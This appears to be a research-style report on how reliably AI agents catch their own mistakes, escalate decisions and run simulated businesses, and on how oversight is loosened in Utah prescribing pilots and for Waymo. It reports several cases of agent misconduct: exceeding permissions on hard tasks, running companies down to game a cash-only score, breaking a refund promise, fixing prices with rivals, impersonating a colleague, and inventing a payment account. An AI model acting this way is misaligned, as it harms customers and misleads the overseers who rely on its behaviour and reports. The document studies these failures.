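A model may miss its own mistake because it doesn't know the right answer or because it never thinks to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The 14 models tested, none of which had reasoning training, were on average 64.5% less likely to fix the mistake when it was in their own reply. A model with this "blind spot" that fixes 80% of mistakes in the user's message would fix only about 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait"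 after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models often knew enough to fix it.

But these mistakes were planted, and many were easy to spot. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. In most of the cases they missed, the models may not have known the right answer.

Part of the blind spot comes from training data. Developers traditionally used examples that contained almost no corrections, probably because people tidy up their work before publishing it. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes reduced its blind spot by 76%.

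Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers software can check. Since only right answers earn a reward, the model benefits from checking its work and catching mistakes. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, began to reflect on its own work during this kind of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody programmed this behaviour in.

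Reasoning also helps with longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when they can see their own earlier mistakes. This effect is just as strong in larger models, but weaker in models that think before they answer. Training on longer examples seems to help too. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined this on 36 tasks. When the training examples were made four times as long, the number of successful attempts in which the agent noticed and repaired its own mistake rose from 27 to 42.

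The 2023 finding is therefore a poor guide to how current models handle maths and code, but it may still apply fairly well to work that software can't check.

### Where long tasks go wrong

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) studied where mistakes enter long tasks. It cited earlier evidence that agents rarely catch their own mistakes, from an analysis by Rahman and colleagues of 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis.

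In 38.5% of runs, the agent never noticed anything wrong after its first mistake. When it did notice, it was usually because of an error message. Without one, it caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

The type of work made a big difference. In software engineering, agents failed to catch the first mistake through their own reasoning 76% of the time, but they still completed 72% of the tasks because failing tests revealed the problem and passing tests confirmed the fix. In computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but completed only 19% of the tasks. Agents need to notice a mistake before they can fix it, but they can notice one without knowing how to fix it.

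Nearly three quarters of the 2,518 runs were computer-use tasks, so the overall recovery rate of 30.5% would probably be higher with a more even mix of tasks. AI models, rather than people, judged whether the agents had noticed their mistakes, and Rahman and colleagues describe their recovery and detection results as directional. The runs also came from models older than GPT-6 Astra.

Models struggle to locate a mistake even when they are looking for one. In one test, six leading models read the records of failed runs and tried to find the first mistake. The best picked the exact step in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs, although it got within three steps about half the time. People also find this difficult. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), human annotators who marked the errors in failed runs reached an agreement score of only 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

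The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more work the agent has to redo. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports a median gap of 17 steps between a mistake and its repair in its computer-use tasks. In one older set of training examples, runs averaged fewer than four steps and a fix followed each mistake immediately. An agent trained on those examples would get little practice at repairing mistakes it notices late. Benchmarks are starting to reflect this difference. *ParaRecover* (2026), for example, tests recent mistakes separately from ones that have already spread.

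Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run and was usually a bad decision or an invented fact. In 68 runs, the agents had evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed it. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

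In one reported run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

The study covers only failed runs, which leaves out most of the mistakes that agents repaired successfully. It therefore can't show how often repair works. An AI model did the annotation, and no human checked the results. Its answers were reasonably close to earlier human labels, though, falling within one step of them in 59% of the runs that could be compared.

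An undo button that returned the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated the mistake.

### Knowing when not to act

An agent can avoid some mistakes by admitting that it doesn't know something or by escalating the decision to a person. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, uses 6,000 questions on 42 topics to test whether models admit what they don't know. It penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance.

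Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. The firm published the first figure below with *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the others in October.

| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
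| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

If two models each answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the one with a 59% guessing rate would give about 24 wrong answers to the other 40, while the one with a 4% rate would give about two. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on this test, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still be bad at detecting which ones it can't answer.

Such a wide range suggests that developers have a lot of control over how often models guess. But progress hasn't been steady. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but it rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. A low rate isn't always good, because a model could achieve one by declining questions it would have answered correctly.

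Sometimes an agent should object to the question itself. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) describes a test with 100 plausible but senseless questions, including one about how a change in code formatting would affect customer retention. GPT-5.5 pushed back on about 45% of them. GPT-5.5 Pro, which does more reasoning, pushed back on about 35%, apparently because it used the extra time to find ways to make sense of the questions. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but the result is still a warning for companies, because a chief executive who asks how much the company will save by closing the bread-machine line may need to hear that closing it would lose money.

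OpenAI has run a test that comes closer to measuring escalation, checking whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when tested without its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra never did, as The Next Web (2026) also reported. That is a large improvement, but an agent could get a perfect score by giving up as soon as a task became difficult.

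A test of whether agents escalate at the right time would also have to count unnecessary escalations. Suppose it costs the appliance company £40 in staff time to check an invoice, and a wrong payment costs £4,000. The agent should ask for a check whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1%. To follow that rule, it has to identify the risky invoices, but the most accurate agent in Princeton's reliability tests could barely distinguish its successes from its failures.

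### Whether a second agent helps

If an agent can't see its own mistakes, a company might ask another agent to look for them. Huang and colleagues tried an early version of this by having three copies of a model debate maths problems. The copies gave nine answers per problem over the course of the debate and got 83.0% of the problems right. When the researchers instead took the most common of nine independent answers, the model got 88.2% right.

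A team of agents can do worse than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on costs, and no software could meet both.

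When agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview built software to detect sepsis, the version built by a team had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the version built by a single agent. When they built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap between team and single agent was only three points. A company therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

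The researchers attribute much of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis software to diffusion of responsibility within the team. Each programmer looked after its own part, so the team was less likely to test the finished software, discover that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the advantage across the five models tested. The evidence for this explanation was weaker for the recommender.

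Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to close the gap:

| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work | Unreliable |
| All agents share a group chat | Helped some models on the sepsis task |
| Every programmer is responsible for safety | Unreliable |
| Programmers escalate safety concerns to the manager | Unreliable |
| One named agent leads on safety and can change any file | Often worked |
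| A named lead, plus a written safety specification from the manager | Most reliable |

Escalating problems to the manager probably failed because an agent has to notice a problem before it can report it. The named lead had to check the whole system and could fix whatever it found. For a similar reason, companies often make one person responsible for a decision.

The study tested only Claude models, and the two goals conflicted, so a low safety score partly reflected a different trade-off rather than a mistake. The researchers also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals, which is closer to strategic work. With Claude Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above that of a single agent. However, another AI model did the scoring, and most of the other models had smaller gaps between teams and single agents to begin with.

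A second model can also help if developers train it specifically to find mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on runs with labelled mistakes and used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a benchmark of terminal tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a coding benchmark. General-purpose models are less reliable at finding mistakes. On software runs, about two in five of GPT-5.5's alarms were false, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed roughly two thirds of the failures.

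For the bread-machine decision, the company could have a second agent look for evidence against the proposal, with access to the original sales records as well as the first agent's summary. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer of this kind could have caught the problem in 74% of their failed runs, though they didn't rerun the tasks to check. It would be better to use a different developer's model for the second agent, because two copies of the same model may well share the same false assumption. The company also wouldn't have a large collection of similar work with the mistakes already marked, which is what made Scout possible.

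### Mistakes without an error message

When a program crashes, the agent that wrote it often gets an error message within seconds, but a strategic mistake produces no such message. Suppose an agent assumes that a large retailer will keep buying the company's kettles after the company stops selling bread machines. The agent's sources are genuine and its sums are right. A year later, the retailer cuts its kettle order by 20%. Dropping the bread machines might be the reason, but so might a cheaper rival or a weak economy, and the agent can't rerun the year with the bread machines still on sale to find out.

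Some mistakes in a strategic proposal are easier to find. An agent can check a forecast against the accounts, and progress on maths and code should make it better at this. The company can also test some assumptions before the closure, for example by asking the retailer about its plans. It could also agree in advance how large a shortfall in orders would trigger a review, then compare orders with the forecast each month after the closure.

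The two-state model gives an idea of how much early warning helps. Suppose a company's strategy has a 2% chance of going wrong each month. If the company takes two months on average to notice and correct the problem, r is 0.5 and its strategy is off course 4% of the time. If it takes 20 months, r is 0.05 and the strategy is off course 29% of the time. But once the company has sold the bread-machine tooling, r for that decision is close to zero, no matter how soon the agent notices the mistake.

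## Whether agents choose well when results come late

The appliance company's agent could get every figure in its proposal right, catch all of its own mistakes, and still make the wrong choice about the bread-machine line. Evidence about that kind of choice is scarce, so researchers have mostly used substitutes. They quickly simulate 500 days of running a company, ask experts to judge an agent's work before anyone knows how it turns out, or score forecasts about events only weeks or months away.

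### Why late results are hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning needs results, but strategic decisions produce few, and those few are a poor guide to whether the decision was good. Suppose closing the bread-machine line would work out well 70% of the time, and moving it to a smaller factory would work out well 60% of the time. If two identical companies each tried a different option, closing would succeed and moving would fail 28% of the time (0.7 × 0.4). The reverse would happen 18% of the time (0.3 × 0.6), and both would succeed or both would fail the other 54% of the time. A model trained on this one comparison would therefore usually see no difference between the options, and when it did see one, the worse option would look better about 39% of the time.

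More results would help show whether an agent chooses well, but it takes many of them. A tester needs about 194 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting that an agent succeeds 60% of the time rather than 50%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A coding agent can make that many attempts in an afternoon, but a company that closes one product line a year would need almost two centuries. The company could pool its results with other companies', but their decisions can be very different, such as closing a bread-machine line and closing a bank branch.

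The delay also causes a problem that machine-learning researchers call credit assignment. If profits rise in the three years after the closure, a developer who wants to reward the agent has to decide how much of the rise came from the closure.

Developers could instead reward good reasoning, whatever the outcome, but someone would have to be able to recognise it. They could also train agents in simulated markets, where results are plentiful. That would work to the extent that the simulated market behaves like the real one.

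### A start-up that runs for 500 days

Two unrelated teams have published benchmarks called CEO-Bench. The one that tests stronger models, *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), puts an agent in charge of a fictional software company called NovaMind. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has after 500 simulated days. If the cash drops below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

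Each simulated week, the agent can use 34 tools any number of times. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research, negotiates with large customers and posts on social media. It can search a database with 19 tables of orders, payments and complaints. But it can't see what customers are willing to pay or how satisfied they are, so it has to infer both from who cancels and what people complain about. The agent can discover some of the 26 customer groups only by paying for market research.

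Costs usually come first and income later. A research project may take weeks and achieve little, while poor support damages the company's reputation long after the agent cuts the support budget. Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect, and they copy general improvements faster than ones aimed at a particular group. The agent also has to take good notes, because the researchers clear its record of past actions every week, leaving only its instructions and a memory file.

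Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. These are some of the results:

| Model | Final cash in best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
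| Fixed rules, no AI model | $15.8 million | Not reported |

Only the first three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with. Four others went bankrupt in every run.

Ranking models by their best run makes erratic models look better than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about $3.8 million, nearly four times its starting cash, if a bankrupt company counts as zero. But it went bankrupt at around day 190 in both of its bad runs. An investor with a hundred start-ups might still be delighted with that average, but the appliance company's board has only one company. The board probably wouldn't want Qwen 3.7 Max's results either, because although it never went bankrupt, it lost almost two thirds of its money in its best run.

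The fixed rules beat every model. They kept prices constant, concentrated on a few groups of customers, and bought more computing capacity when usage rose. But Chen and colleagues found these rules by trying different settings in the simulator and keeping the best, which no chief executive can do. The result shows that a simple, steady plan could have made a lot of money, not that an agent should have known which plan to choose. It is harder to excuse the 13 models that ended with less cash than they started with.

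The agents also pursued the score in ways that a real board might dislike, even if it had asked for as much cash as possible by a set date. Claude Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base, then let it fall to zero partway through the simulation and kept the cash. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420. Of the three agents that made money, only Claude Fable 5 still had a business at the end. Running the company down was a good strategy because the score counts only cash.

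Weaker agents tended to give up on growth early. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash, while Claude Fable 5 was still changing its plans near the end. Chen and colleagues compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with three models that did badly. The two stronger models were better at finding the most effective advertising channel for each group and at forecasting their cash four weeks ahead. They also used the word "if" more often in their notes, which the researchers treat as a sign of planning for different outcomes. Counting "if" is a crude measure, and five models are too few to show what causes success, but the forecasting result is encouraging because real companies need to forecast their cash.

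Some of the difficulty comes from competition, since the task was much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers removed the competitor. In a version that lasted only 50 days, every model they tested still finished with less than it started with. Long delays therefore can't fully explain the poor results, although 50 days may be too short for a new company to earn back what it spends.

The software around the model mattered too. Fable 5 did worse inside Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse inside Codex, two products built mainly for programming. The agents took far fewer actions per simulated day, and the researchers suspect the products' built-in instructions, written for software engineers, were responsible. A company that buys an agent because its model did well on this benchmark could therefore get quite different behaviour.

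Results improved greatly between versions. The best run rose from $71,000 with Opus 4.7 to $2.4 million with Opus 4.8, and from $33,000 with GPT-5.5 to $11.3 million with GPT-5.6 Sol. With three runs per model, some of this improvement could be luck. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, and at least one of them could very likely beat the fixed rules.

### Four advisers who disagree

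In the other benchmark called CEO-BENCH, from *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model moves money between a company's divisions after hearing from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. Each executive has some private information and different priorities. The model has to say which divisions to take money from, which to give it to, how much to move, and why. The benchmark has no market or final bank balance.

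The 13 scenarios are set in seven invented companies. Some take place over several rounds, so earlier choices limit later ones. Most have more than one acceptable answer. A program with fixed rules scores each plan on whether it weighs the executives' advice, is suitably bold, takes account of past decisions and stays within the company's constraints.

| Model | Weighing advice | Boldness | Use of history | Obeying constraints | Overall |
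|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-27B | 78 | 70 | 72 | 93 | 73.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81 | 68 | 74 | 91 | 71.9 |
| Qwen-Plus | 74 | 61 | 67 | 86 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69 | 63 | 65 | 82 | 65.8 |
| Nemotron-9B | 66 | 58 | 62 | 79 | 63.9 |

Every model did best at obeying the constraints and worst at boldness. The most common fault was moving too little money, which happened in 21 of the 65 attempts.

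In one case, a division has a fast-growing market, but the company has a lot of debt and only 8.2 months of cash left. The marketing chief wants to move 20–25% of the budget to the division. The technology chief warns that the division can't absorb more than six percentage points until it has better infrastructure. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12%, put off the rest, and scored 85. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the marketing chief's advice, moved 21%, and scored 54. Dai and colleagues call this mistake "single-advisor capture".

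In the second case, which is closer to the bread machines, the company has spent two rounds putting more money into a growing division when the division's market shrinks by 35%. Qwen-Plus moved 22% of the budget and scored 88, and its willingness to act was, unusually, an advantage. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3%, on the grounds that the division still had long-term potential, and scored 35. People also have trouble abandoning a project they have already paid for.

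These results can't show what the best current models would do, because all five models tested are small or old. Each model attempted each scenario only once, and the hardest category contained just three scenarios, so one bad answer could sharply lower a model's average there. A single model also played the chief executive and all four other executives, so it never had to respond to a finance director who kept objecting.

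A high score in this benchmark also means that a plan fits the designers' view of good management, whereas an agent in the start-up benchmark could make money with an odd strategy. The designers' emphasis on boldness draws partly on a McKinsey analysis of 1,600 firms, in which those that moved more than half of their capital spending between divisions over a decade created much more value than less active firms. But successful firms may move more money because they have more promising places to put it, in which case the 21 timid answers might have been less wrong than they look.

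### Eight agents in one market

In both of those tests, the agent doesn't compete with other agents. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight companies in the same market, each run by a different model. The companies start identical, with $500,000 in cash and some inventory. Every seven days for 500 simulated days, each agent sets its prices, orders inventory, and decides what to spend on marketing, research and customer service. It can also expand its capacity or make sealed bids for large orders, but it can't see its rivals' accounts. A research project typically takes 45 to 150 days.

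The team also wrote fixed rules for running a company, which it chose through a separate search over 75 simulated worlds. It then ran nine versions of the market, one with all eight models and eight in which the rules replaced a different model. Each version ran three times under different economic conditions, which gave 24 results for each model and 24 for the rules.

| Who ran the company | Average profit or loss | Bankruptcies in 24 runs |
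|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | 0 |
| Fixed rules | −$47,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | 9 |

Five of the eight models lost money on average, and 145 of the 216 companies ended with a loss. The rules also lost money, and eight companies competing for the same customers may leave little profit for anyone, so a loss doesn't prove bad judgement. It is more useful to compare the models with the rules, which three of the eight beat. GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the test, made a return of about 23% on the company's starting value.

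When the team repeated the markets under one set of conditions, the average ranking stayed the same. But Qwen 3.8 Max sometimes lost money, so its small profit may have been luck. The team also didn't test the strongest models from Anthropic and Google, and it gave each agent at most an hour and 32 replies to make a week's decisions.

The two OpenAI models made money differently. GPT-6 Astra kept cutting unneeded stock and capacity, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent more on marketing and capacity to increase sales, then shrank the company when demand weakened. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote itself rules for when to reverse a pricing or budget decision, a sensible precaution when acting before results are known. Doubao Seed 1.8, which came last, tended to copy one rival's prices and sometimes undercut them.

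An agent's choices also affected the other seven companies. On average, each rival ended up about $50,000 better off with GPT-6 Astra in the market than with the fixed rules, and about $32,000 worse off with GPT-5.6 Sol. Yan and colleagues hypothesize that GPT-6 Astra's rivals gained because they cut their spending by more than they lost in sales. Most of the effects between particular pairs of agents were too unstable to rely on.

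In the markets where an agent ran every company, the companies lost money in total under all three sets of conditions. One firm might gain by handing decisions to GPT-6 Astra, but it might not keep that gain once its rivals did the same. This matters for the argument that competition will push companies to let agents decide.

### Vending machines and a real shop

An older test, Vending-Bench, has an agent run a simulated vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock by email and setting prices, with the goal of finishing with as much money as possible. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. Andon Labs, which runs the test, reported that the model had also promised a customer a refund and decided not to pay it, and had arranged with rival agents to fix prices. These actions increased its earnings, so a high score on this test can reflect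 misconduct as well as good business decisions.

Chen and colleagues raise a different objection, that the language model playing the suppliers in Vending-Bench can reward an agent for promises no real supplier would believe. An agent might do well because it is good at persuading another language model. For this reason, the start-up benchmark uses fixed equations to determine almost every outcome.

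Real customers are also good at finding an agent's weaknesses. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, and told people to pay into an account it had made up. It also failed to accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15.

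A second version of the shopkeeper, with newer models and better tools, mostly made a profit, but staff could still talk it into poor deals. Anthropic had added another agent to act as its chief executive, which helped little. That agent came from the same family of models and was also easily persuaded. Making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped a lot.

The shop is the only one of these tests that used real money, but its decisions were small and the results came quickly. An agent that underpriced metal cubes one day could raise the price the next, and it had hardly any chance to make a mistake that would take years to appear.

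### When experts mark the work

Instead of waiting for a result, researchers can also ask experts whether the agent's choice looks good. METR did this in the November update from Kinniment and colleagues, which also reported the 27-hour time horizon. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

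Designing a test is somewhat like making a strategic decision, because the designer has to choose what is worth measuring from endless possibilities, and it may be months before anyone knows whether the test was useful. METR's staff considered none of the tests that AI designed useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the same kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier.

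Those two findings can both be true, because a design can be competent enough to pass and still not be one that a busy research group would choose to build. The same is true of many business proposals. If this is the right reading, agents have improved faster at producing respectable proposals than at having ideas that experts want to use, and an approver would see more and more proposals that are hard to fault but not worth doing.

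Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a purer test of judgement than most, because nobody can look up the answer or run a program to check it. In September, METR (2026) included a set of rated conceptual arguments among five tasks it gave Claude Opus 5.5 when assessing how much the model could speed up Anthropic's research.

The experts who mark the work may be wrong. An unusual idea that turns out very well can look foolish at first, and a model that learned to please METR's researchers would presumably learn to avoid such ideas. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Even so, the rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is the best sign so far that judgement is improving along with other abilities, though it lags behind them.

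### Forecasts as a test of judgement

Forecasting has a great advantage over expert marking, because events eventually settle who was right. A tournament asks forecasters for the probability that something will happen by a certain date. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

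Over many forecasts, the score rewards good judgement even when some outcomes are bad. If closing the bread-machine line has a 70% chance of raising profits, a forecaster who says 70% in cases like this will look wrong about three times in ten, but over a few hundred questions will score better than someone who says 95%. A tournament can include that many questions in a season.

In October 2025, a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on a benchmark called ForecastBench, while the best model had 0.101 (lower is better). That is roughly the difference between always giving a probability of 71% or 72% to what actually happens and always giving 68%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, projected from the trend that models would catch up in about November 2026, with a range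 from the end of 2025 to early 2028. Models have improved so much on other measures since then that they may well have caught up already.

Equalling superforecasters would be a considerable achievement and would support letting agents advise on strategy, but it wouldn't settle whether they should make the decisions. Forecasting tournaments supply the questions, whereas much of the work in a strategic decision is thinking of the options. The appliance company might do better to license its bread-machine brand to a rival than to close the line or keep it, but nobody had raised that option.

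A decision also depends on conditional forecasts. The company needs to know what will happen to its kettle orders if it closes the line, and what will happen if it doesn't. It can check only one of those forecasts, because it can do only one of the two things. An agent could have an excellent record of forecasting elections and interest rates but consistently misjudge how retailers react, and the company would have little chance of finding out beforehand.

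### How often executives get it wrong

None of the three company benchmarks includes a measure of how human executives would do on the same task. That is a serious gap, because to deserve the job, an agent only has to be better at strategy than the person who does it now.

Human executives have an unimpressive record. Paul Nutt, a management researcher at Ohio State University, studied 356 decisions at medium and large organisations in the United States and Canada, and concluded in 1999 that half had failed. He blamed managers who imposed a solution, looked at few alternatives and relied on their power to push a plan through. The agent that settles early on cutting costs similarly looks at few alternatives, but an agent should be able to examine ten more easily than a busy executive can.

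But Nutt judged a decision largely by whether the organisation carried it out and stuck with it. A sensible plan that the staff refused to follow would count as a failure, and better analysis might not have prevented that.

Figures for mergers vary even more with the definition. A 2011 Harvard Business Review article by Clayton Christensen and others put the failure rate at between 70% and 90%. But studies of share prices have tended to find that mergers slightly raise the combined value of the two companies on average. Most of that gain goes to the sellers, so a deal can create value and still disappoint the buyer.

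If half of strategic decisions fail, there seems to be a lot of room for agents to do better, but how much depends on why the decisions fail. Some failures come from haste, vanity or poor arithmetic, which a good agent could avoid. Others come from events that an agent could not have predicted either. Nobody knows how many failures are of each kind. An agent that raised the success rate from 50% to 60% would be extremely valuable, but by the calculation above, a company would need nearly 200 decisions to be reasonably sure of noticing the improvement.

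### How far a simulation can count

An agent's failure in a simulation is stronger evidence than its success. If an agent goes bankrupt in a simplified market, with good data and tools that always work, a board has good reason not to let it run a real company. Only three of the models tested as start-up chief executives made money in their best runs. Two of them also went bankrupt in one of their three attempts, and the third went bankrupt in two. On that evidence, no model in the test was ready to run a company alone.

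Success is harder to interpret because both benchmarks simplify business. CEO Arena leaves out borrowing, hiring, regulation and direct communication between the companies, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether its results apply to real firms. The start-up benchmark includes more, but it represents the product by a single quality score. Neither simulates a founder too attached to a factory to close it, or a customer that hasn't disclosed that a rival is about to buy it.

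Developers could also use simulations to train agents' judgement. An agent could run a hundred thousand imaginary companies and get a clear result from each, which would solve the shortage of examples. It would probably learn some things that apply anywhere, such as keeping enough cash for a bad quarter and cutting spending before the money runs out. GPT-6 Astra tends to trim idle stock, which would help most real companies. But the agent would also learn the simulator's peculiarities, and once developers train on a benchmark, a rising score is no longer good evidence of better judgement.

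The hardest part of building a simulator is specifying how the market works. To simulate closing the bread-machine line, a programmer would have to specify how the big retailer responds. It might keep buying the kettles, or it might give the whole shelf to a competitor. If the company knew which, it could decide easily without a simulation.

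## Whether organisations remove approval as agents improve

An organisation might stop requiring approval because an agent has built up a good record, because staff are tired of approving things, or because rivals have already stopped requiring it. Only the first is a reason to expect the agent to make good decisions on its own.

### Acne cream in Utah

Utah has the clearest example of removing approval in planned stages. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions there that its AI system writes without a doctor. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician must check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go to the pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10%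 of prescriptions each month.

The state has limited the harm a mistake can do. The system can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, and the pilot runs for one year unless the state renews it. Patients who don't improve go to a clinician, and Nolla sends the state monthly reports on outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so most wrong prescriptions are easy to reverse.

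In these accounts, the stages depend on the number of patients, not on how well the system performs. If the physician found no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be almost 3% (at 95% confidence). After 500 cases without a mistake, it could be as high as 0.6%. Nolla says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which would be much stronger evidence if those cases resembled its real patients.

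An earlier Utah pilot gives some reason for caution about tests of that kind. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that doctors have already written. Before the launch, Doctronic's data showed its recommendations matching doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Disagreements were therefore more than nine times as common as the earlier figure implied, but the sample was small, and two doctors might also disagree about some renewals. Doctors were still reviewing the system's work at the time of the Fierce Healthcare report.

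In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They urged the state to suspend it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from its list. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews. In another pilot, Utah requires physicians to agree with more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before review loosens, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

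The advocacy group Public Citizen rightly objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that designs like these make human review episodic instead of continuous. A monthly check of one prescription in ten can estimate the system's error rate, but it will miss about nine in ten errors and find the rest only after the prescriptions have gone out. Such sampling seems acceptable for acne cream, but it would be useless for a decision a company makes once a year.

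### Waymo's average and California's freeways

Waymo's driverless taxis have a much longer record than any AI that prescribes medicine. The company says its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. California barred them from its freeways despite that record, as Potter (2026) points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

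On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed a freeway ban on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them, but kept driving on ordinary streets.

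The ban seems harsh if you judge driverless cars by their average safety, which can hide a high crash rate in construction zones. Suppose people have one injury crash per million miles everywhere, while driverless cars have 0.18 outside freeway construction zones and 20 inside them. If one mile in every thousand is in such a zone, then over 100 million miles people would have 100 injury crashes and driverless cars about 20, even though the driverless cars would be too dangerous to allow near road crews.

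The department also had evidence that the problem would continue. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because of similar incidents. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened despite the corrections that followed. Waymo's cars run similar software, so a flaw in one car probably affects many others.

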